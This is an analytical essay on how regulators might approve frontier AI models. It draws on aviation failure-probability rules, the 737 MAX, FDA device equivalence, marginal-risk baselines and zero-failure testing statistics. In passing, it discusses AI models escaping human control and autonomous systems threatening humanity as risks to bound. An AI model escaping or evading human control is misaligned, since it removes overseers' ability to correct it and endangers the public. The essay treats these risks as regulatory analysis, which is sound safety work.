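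A delay withholds these benefits only to the extent that the new model is better than the ones people can already use, and only for as long as the delay lasts. Someone who waits three months for a better coding assistant loses much less than a patient with no treatment. The loss is greater if the new model can do something valuable that older ones cannot.

Castro also argues that refusing a model would prevent little harm, because foreign developers would continue to release models that anyone could download. This is a good reason to lower L_approval, which should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. But close substitutes would also reduce the loss from refusal, because hospitals could use them to fix their software.

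Supporters of pre-approval emphasise L_approval. Amodei writes that AI could help produce biological weapons that threaten millions, and that autonomous systems could in extreme cases threaten humanity. A cancer patient who takes a risky drug can consent to the risk and may benefit, whereas people who die in an epidemic started with a model's help may never have used the model. The harm may also be permanent. A regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it a few months later, but nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model once its files are public.

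Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation. For medicines discovered with AI's help, he thinks slow regulation is the bigger worry and wants faster approval. That is consistent with wanting stricter control of the models themselves, because mistakes in regulating medicines and models cause different losses.

An AI regulator may also face less one-sided pressure than the FDA has. Developers and their customers know which model they are waiting for and can complain about the delay. The victims of a wrong approval can be hard to identify, since a company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used AI.

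### When the possible loss is very large

Suppose that delaying a safe model for three months would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. The confidence required then depends on the expected loss if the model is dangerous and the regulator releases it anyway:

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Highest acceptable chance that the model is dangerous | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 2 | 50% |
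| $1 trillion | 1 in 101 | about 99% |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,001 | about 99.99% |
| No limit | Zero | 100% |

If the loss has no limit, no finite amount of testing is enough. Even a finite loss can matter more than the test results. Suppose experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10% before testing, and the model then passes a test that 90% of safe models would pass but only 2.5% of dangerous ones. The chance that it is dangerous falls to 1 in 325. A regulator who puts the loss at $1 trillion should approve the model, but one who puts it at $10 trillion should refuse, because the cut-off for approval is then 1 in 1,001.

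The two regulators disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be. A second, independent test of the same quality would bring them to the same decision by lowering the chance to about 1 in 11,700. But estimates of the worst case can easily differ by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on whether people imagine a few crippled hospitals or a pandemic. Few tests provide enough evidence to offset a gap that large, and repeating a test adds little if every version has the same flaw.

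### Can any imagined catastrophe justify refusal?

Opponents can raise a serious objection to this rule. If a large enough loss can outweigh any amount of reassuring evidence, anyone can block any product by imagining a large enough catastrophe. A regulator who applied the rule this way would have to refuse even a spreadsheet program if someone described a disaster it might conceivably cause.

Supporters could answer that every real loss has a ceiling. Killing everyone alive would mean about 8 billion deaths. If delaying a safe model would lead to 1,000 deaths, the highest acceptable chance that a model would kill everyone is about 1 in 8 million. That standard is finite, but it is hard to see how a developer could meet it, and people who count future generations would set the ceiling much higher. L_approval is an expected loss, so if a "dangerous" model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing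 everyone, the loss is 8 million lives and the highest acceptable chance that a model is dangerous rises to about 1 in 8,000.

A stronger answer is that people can imagine a catastrophe from refusing a model as well as from approving one. A refused model might have helped scientists stop the next pandemic. If both losses are infinite, the formula no longer automatically favors refusal. It gives no answer, and the regulator has to ask which catastrophe is more likely. A catastrophe should therefore count only as far as someone can explain how it would happen and give evidence for the steps.

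Amodei would let the government block models only over four named dangers, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. He says Anthropic previously favoured only transparency rules because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He has since come to support binding rules because he thinks the evidence now exists. That evidence is much stronger for some of the four dangers than for others. Mythos has shown what a model can do in cybersecurity, but Amodei writes only that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

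A regulator could treat these dangers as the FDA treats a drug company's claims. It would require a written account of how the harm would occur, a probability for each step, and a range for the size of the loss, all before anyone sees the test results. For a danger like an engineered pandemic, that range would still be very wide, and the regulator would have to choose a figure within it on grounds other than tests of the model.

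## How aircraft certification limits remaining risk

Aircraft regulators sort the ways an airliner's systems can fail into classes by how bad the outcome would be, and set a maximum probability for each class. They do not put a figure on the loss from a crash. The American rule is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, and the European Union has a closely matching rule, CS 25.1309. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, revised the American rule in August 2024, partly to bring it closer to the European one.

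### Severity and probability

The rule applies to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults causes it. The regulation describes the permitted probabilities only in words. The numbers come from non-binding guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
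|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

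Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit, and manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor ones. The limits are approximate. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a probability up to three times the stated limit.

From major upwards, each step in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. Under the expected-loss rule, the regulator is acting as if a catastrophic failure were about 100 times as bad as a hazardous one. The boundary between those two classes is somewhat arbitrary. A catastrophic failure is one that causes multiple deaths, meaning two or more, so a failure that kills one passenger is allowed to be 100 times as frequent as one that kills two. Canada's aviation regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic, but the FAA rejected this in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), because the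 change would have broken with established practice and the European definition.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators devised the figure during and after the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA sets out their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. The limit for all such accidents together should therefore be one in 10 million hours.
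3. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

The result is

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

All three inputs were rough. The tolerated risk was also based on the level of risk airlines had already achieved, and nobody seems to have asked passengers what they would accept. The FAA defends the figure mainly on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It adds that the numbers are not accident-rate targets.

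The assumption of 100 conditions matters because the limit applies to each condition separately. Suppose a successful airliner sells 5,000 copies and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million. A single catastrophic condition that just meets the limit has about a 26% chance of occurring in that time. If 100 independent conditions all just met it, the fleet would have about 30 crashes. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit. Still, an AI regulator would need its own overall limit and its own estimate of how many dangers have to share it, because "one in a billion" was calculated for airliners.

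British nuclear regulators, who use two limits instead of one, also consider what it would cost to reduce the risk further. Between the limits, an operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting each further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over a plant's life, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, so the benefit is £200,000. The operator would probably have to install the valve if it cost £300,000, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but could refuse if it cost £20 million.

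### From a list of hazards to a fault tree

A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list everything the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and they assign the result a severity class. These assignments are a matter of judgement, and the manufacturer makes them early because they determine how safe the design has to be. The engineers also have to consider combinations of failures, since several minor ones at once can cause a catastrophe.

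They then build fault trees for the serious conditions, working back from each bad outcome to the faults that could cause it. If either of two faults would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a close approximation when both are small. If both faults are needed and are independent, they multiply the probabilities.

Take an aircraft with two flight-control channels, either of which can fly it alone. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, and both channels work at take-off. Then

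- the chance that a given channel fails during a flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵
- the chance that both fail is (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰
- the average probability per flight hour is 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one in 4 billion, comfortably within the limit. Engineers have used parts that fail once in 100,000 hours to build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose one channel failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating in the compartment that houses the two computers. The aircraft would then lose both channels about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one channel failure in 13,000.

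Much of the work therefore goes into finding shared causes of failure. Engineers inspect the design zone by zone for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also study outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could hit several systems at once, and look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that would affect every channel. One of the FAA's examples of a shared weakness is a sensor that supplies several systems.

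### Hidden failures and single failures

An unnoticed fault can also undermine the calculation. Suppose the second channel is a spare that mechanics check only once every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, there is a 1% chance that it has failed. The risk of losing both channels is then about 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, again 100 times the limit. Mechanics would have to check the spare every 10 hours to keep the risk within the limit.

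The 2024 revision tightened the rules for such cases. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. The total probability of the hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure is present, the chance of a catastrophe must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per hour. These requirements apply in addition to the overall limit of one in a billion. In an FAA example, one pair of failures has a combined probability of one in a billion per flight, but the design is unacceptable because the hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present.

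The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This makes statistical sense because nobody can test one part for long enough to show directly that it fails only once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Two independent parts each need a failure probability of only about 1 in 30,000 for the chance of both failing to be one in a billion, and airlines' experience can support a claim of that size. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

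The only general exception is for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen. The FAA forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to make that case. For a related new rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked the agency to leave out single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused, with Boeing's support, saying that this would reduce safety.

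All this makes the tolerated risk, r*, unusually precise, but the FAA gives no number for c, the confidence that a design meets it. Instead, the agency asks for "convincing evidence". It warns that data on component failures are often imprecise, tells manufacturers to allow for this with cautious assumptions, and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not make the design acceptable. These precautions are sensible, but two careful officials could still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough.

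### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can measure how often metal parts crack and electronic parts burn out. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first flight and causes trouble whenever conditions trigger it. Installing the same program in two channels gives no protection against the mistake, because both copies contain it. Engineers usually can't test every possible state of a complex system.

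Regulators therefore look at how the manufacturer developed the software. The FAA defines development assurance as planned, systematic work to establish "to an adequate level of confidence" that engineers have found and corrected errors. For software, the FAA and its European counterpart accept an industry standard called DO-178C. It has five levels, which depend on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to:

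| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The higher levels also require more independent checking and more thorough tests. Suppose a program pushes the aircraft's nose down if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level C, the tests must run the nose-down command at least once. At level B, they must also include a case in which the command does not run. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change whether the command runs on its own, which takes at least four tests.

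Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives makes software fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept a rigorous process instead because they cannot measure a failure rate that low. Such a process is good at catching code that departs from its requirements. Manufacturers also have to check that the requirements are right, which is harder because the checkers may share the writers' assumptions.

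### The 737 MAX

The program in that example is a simplified version of MCAS, the flight-control software that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

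Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" in its hazard assessment. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, pull back on the controls, adjust the stabiliser and, if necessary, cut power to its motor.

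That one judgement relaxed most of the later requirements. The permitted probability of failure was 1 in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. Indonesian investigators found that the classification also meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis, including a fault tree.

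Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but only to the movement of the stabiliser. The Safety Board pointed out that a faulty sensor would also set off several alarms, including violent shaking of the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. In the Indonesian crash, the crew had to deal with these alarms while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and later made MCAS more powerful by letting the system move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international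 panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted.

The two crashes happened within the fleet's first million flights, which is very roughly one crash per million flight hours. That rate is about a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. MCAS had largely done what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the hazard assessment, and every later calculation relied on that assessment. A stricter limit for catastrophic failures would have made no difference, because Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic.

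Regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing had redesigned the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it. In a 2020 certification reform law, Congress instructed the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance. The FAA now expects manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. It also says manufacturers should not use pilots as a substitute for good design.

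One remaining weakness is pilot error, whose probability the FAA still considers infeasible to estimate. If a warning is recognisable and the required action is reasonable, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will act correctly. But if a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and pilots recover 99 times in 100, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate. An AI developer makes the same kind of assumption when it treats a model's errors as minor because a person will check the output. The developer should have to show how often people actually catch those errors.

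### Machine learning in the cockpit

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical settings learned from data. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves. It still insists that using AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

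EASA's first proposed specifications for AI, published in November 2025, cover systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight, including those trained by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. It also wants to leave room for "controlled experimentation" where the risks are lower (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance for more automated systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

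Like development assurance, the European approach relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built the system. A developer would have to show that its training data are accurate and represent the conditions the system will meet. It would also have to test how well the model handles new data and disturbances, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor performance after release. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough. This lesson also applies to the 737 MAX.

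In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA set out plans to start with low-risk uses and to distinguish systems that stop learning before release from those that continue to learn in service. Engineers can test a fixed version of a system that has stopped learning before it is approved, but if a system keeps changing, evidence about the approved version may soon be out of date.

Both agencies can ask for this evidence because an aircraft component has a defined job. A system that helps pilots find the runway operates within a known range of altitudes, weather and airports, and engineers can work out what would happen if it pointed to the wrong place. EASA advises other authorities to ask developers about a system's intended function and operating limits before discussing how to approve it. It also suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.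 An aviation regulator could therefore accept a general-purpose model for a specific, checked task, such as drafting a maintenance document. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the same model for public release would have no complete list of functions to start the hazard assessment from.

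## How medical devices are compared with products already on the market

The FDA lets makers sell most of the new medical devices it reviews once they show that each device is much like one already on the market, without independent proof that it is safe and effective. The regulator then doesn't have to analyse every hazard afresh, which makes the method tempting for AI models, whose hazards nobody can list in full.

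### Three routes to market

American law has sorted devices into three classes since 1976. For class I devices, such as bandages, general rules on matters like registration and manufacturing quality are enough. Class II devices, such as blood glucose meters, also need special controls, which can include performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that need more than this, and it includes many implants and life-supporting machines. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The rest usually take one of three routes:

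| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker must show | Rough number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market | 3,000 |
| De Novo classification | New types of device with low or moderate risk | General or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | A few dozen |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Evidence about the device itself gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | A few dozen |

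According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of the devices that needed review went through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. Once a device has passed through De Novo, later devices can use it as their predicate.

"Reasonable assurance" has no numerical threshold. The FDA weighs the probable benefit to the intended patients against the probable harm. In a 510(k) review, it tolerates roughly as much risk as the predicate carries, and it gives no figure for how sure it must be that the new device matches the predicate. Clearance is also a weaker finding than approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company that presents a cleared device as officially approved misbrands it.

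### How the FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

One example in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a non-binding guide, is an artificial knee with a new coating. The reviewer works through five questions:

1. Is there a legally marketed predicate? The maker names a knee implant with a different coating.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? Yes.
3. Do they have the same technology? No, because the coatings differ chemically.
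4. Does the difference raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? No. For both knees, the reviewer needs to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone.
5. Do the data show that the new knee is as safe and effective as the old one? The maker can borrow test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating, but the hip cannot be the predicate.

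A device can fail at the second question. Suppose the FDA has cleared a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue, and the maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Surgeons would have to destroy much more tissue, in a maze-like pattern, which carries a greater risk of damaging the heart. The FDA treats this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval or a similar application. The FDA says failures at the fourth question are rare.

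The data for the fifth question usually come from laboratory tests, simulations or animal studies. Companies don't typically submit clinical data, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018). A device that is riskier than its predicate generally fails, but the FDA may clear it if its benefit is at least as large as the predicate's and the agency still judges it to be as safe and effective overall as the predicate. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty about a technology that is important for public health.

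### Residual risk without a fixed number

Device makers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and most follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer writes down its criteria, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. If a risk is too high, engineers first try to make the design inherently safer. They then add protective features, such as alarms, and use warnings only for the risks that remain.

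When a risk still exceeds the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh that risk. The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. This allows a life-sustaining pump to carry risks that nobody would accept in a thermometer. But two makers of the same kind of pump could both follow the standard even if one accepted a fatal overdose rate ten times the other's. A regulator that relied on such a standard for AI would have to examine the developer's criteria for acceptable risk as well as whether the developer met them.

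### The metal-on-metal hip

Comparing each device with an earlier one can go wrong even if every comparison looks reasonable. The best-known case is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. It had a metal ball moving in a metal socket, whereas most artificial hips have at least one plastic or ceramic surface. The metal surfaces could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue.

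The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips.

In 2013, researchers writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that had gone out of use because so many failed. The FDA explains that the law rules out a predicate if the agency has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. A device that surgeons stopped using can still qualify. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, cites metal-on-metal hips as a case in which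 people failed to appreciate how much new versions differed from their predicates.

Confidence also falls as the chain of comparisons gets longer. If a reviewer is 95% sure that each device is as safe as the one before it, and the judgements are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is about 60%.

### Should equivalence be replaced?

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request and concluded in 2011 that it could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as companies only had to show equivalence to an earlier device. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale before 1976, so a chain of comparisons that began with one of them might never include a proper safety review. The institute did not conclude that most cleared devices were unsafe. It recommended a new system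 that would assess devices before sale and monitor them throughout their lives.

FDA officials replied that the agency should keep the 510(k) route and improve it. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, rejected the report, and the industry pointed to research showing that fewer than 1% of cleared devices led to the most serious kind of recall. That figure is reassuring about the typical device, but it gives an implant in 93,000 people the same weight as a device that hardly anyone used, and it leaves out failures that nobody reports.

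Defenders can make a better argument from the hip case. Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices. They could use the 510(k) route only because their type was on sale before 1976 and the FDA had not yet ordered manufacturers to apply for premarket approval. The agency issued that order in 2016, 40 years after the law passed. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against equivalence for glucose meters than against a temporary exception that lasted for decades.

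In the 2014 guide, the FDA also ruled out "split predicates", in which a company matches a new device's intended use to one earlier device and its technology to another with a different use. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. In 2023 draft guidance, the FDA recommended choosing predicates with no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. These changes reduce drift, but most devices still reach the market by comparison with an earlier one.

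### The choice of baseline for AI

An AI regulator that copied the 510(k) route would struggle with the second question, about intended use, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The FDA does allow broad descriptions for some products, such as a scalpel for "cutting tissue", with no disease named. A regulator could describe a model just as broadly, but surgeons know what a scalpel can do, while a new model may have dangerous abilities that an older model with the same description lacked. The regulator would then have to rely almost entirely on the fourth question, about new safety concerns, to catch such dangers.

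AI developers already make a looser comparison when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, what people can find through web search, the best models from some past year, the models available now, or one rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

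The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a regulator refuses any model that raises an amateur group's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by more than 1 percentage point. With the new model, the group would have a 5% chance. The other figures are equally hypothetical:

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI or web search | 0.5% | 4.5 points | Refuse |
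| Web search | 1% | 4 points | Refuse |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.5% | 3.5 points | Refuse |
| Best models with strong safeguards today | 4.5% | 0.5 points | Approve |
| A rival's poorly protected model | 5% | None | Approve |

Two of these baselines appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the comparison when defining whether a model could help a team develop novel biological weapons. Elsewhere, the policy lets Anthropic argue that its models are less worrying given the risks other developers' systems already pose. The two comparisons are compatible because the first identifies a dangerous ability and the second helps decide whether to proceed anyway. If the second plays a major role in that decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks.

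*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six developers explicitly or implicitly considered rivals' models in their safety policies. OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

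Other industries tend to choose a more demanding comparison. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A developer that compares itself with its least careful rival is using nearly the opposite standard.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

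### Ten negligible increases

Suppose a regulator considers a 10% increase in risk negligible and compares each new model with the riskiest one already available. If ten releases in a row each add 10%, the total risk becomes

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would then have a chance of about 1 in 385. After 20 releases, the risk would be 6.7 times as high. With several developers each releasing a few models a year, ten releases could take less than a year, and every one of them would have passed.

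*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the regulator allowed a total increase of 10% over the risk on a stated date, the second release in the example would fail, because it would bring the increase to 21%. The developers would then have to share one allowance, and the regulator would need a fair way to divide it.

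### When refusing a model protects nobody

The argument for judging a new model by its marginal risk is strong. If people can already do any harm it enables just as easily with another model, refusing it protects nobody and withholds its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that anyone can download, but notes that most evaluations still don't compare them systematically with what is already available.

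The defence depends on the new model adding no risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a criminal may not know about the rival's more dangerous model, may have trouble switching to it, or may do more damage by using both. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach more patients. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how good the rival's safeguards are.

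The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second nearly doubles the risk. When the total risk is already very high, though, a reckless developer looks almost harmless because it adds so little. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The first two together have a 96% chance, and the third raises it to 99.2%. Each developer can truthfully say it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two.

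A single developer may be unable to stop the others, which is Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety recommendations alone. But a national regulator can restrict all three developers, so it has no reason to treat the other two as fixed. It should count a rival's model in the baseline only if it cannot remove that model from use, for example because people have already downloaded it or can get it from abroad.

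## How much safety testing can prove

Whichever baseline a regulator chooses, someone still has to measure the new model's risk, and the evidence is often a test in which nothing went wrong. If a developer sends a model 300 requests for help with a crime and the model refuses them all, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100.

### The zero-failure rule

If every trial has the same probability p of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting

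(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
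| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, while making the limit on the failure rate 100 times stricter takes 100 times as many. To support a limit of p at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3/p trials if none fail and about 4.7/p if one fails.

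The rule can also reject models that meet the limit. A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 95% test. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a much safer model or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Side effects too rare for drug trials

Drug regulators accept safety data that can reveal only fairly common side effects. ICH E1, an international guideline on drugs for long-term use, is in force at the FDA and its Japanese counterpart, the PMDA. Under the guideline, 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to study side effects over six months, when the aim is to observe events that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. This is similar to the result from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 0.5% if there are no cases among 600 patients. The guideline also accepts 100 patients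 treated for at least a year, which can rule out only side effects that occur in more than about 3% of patients in that time.

A typical new medicine reaches the market after tests on about 1,700 patients, including those treated for shorter periods. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 16% chance of appearing among them. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have that side effect. Even if one case appears in a trial, it may not alert doctors to the problem. If the side effect is a heart attack, for example, doctors would expect a few anyway and would have to compare the numbers with and without the drug.

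An upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies use the upper limit 3/n, where n is the number of trial patients, to assign a frequency to some side effects that doctors first report after a drug goes on sale. If none of 1,500 trial patients had the side effect, its stated frequency could be 1 in 500 even if the true one is 1 in 50,000.

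The limit also depends on the researchers noticing every case. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Demonstrating the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is ten times as many hours as the fleet of 5,000 airliners in the earlier example would fly. Engineers can use fault trees to avoid such long tests for hardware, but not for software.

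In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

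They also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

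Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe before testing starts that the program is that reliable.

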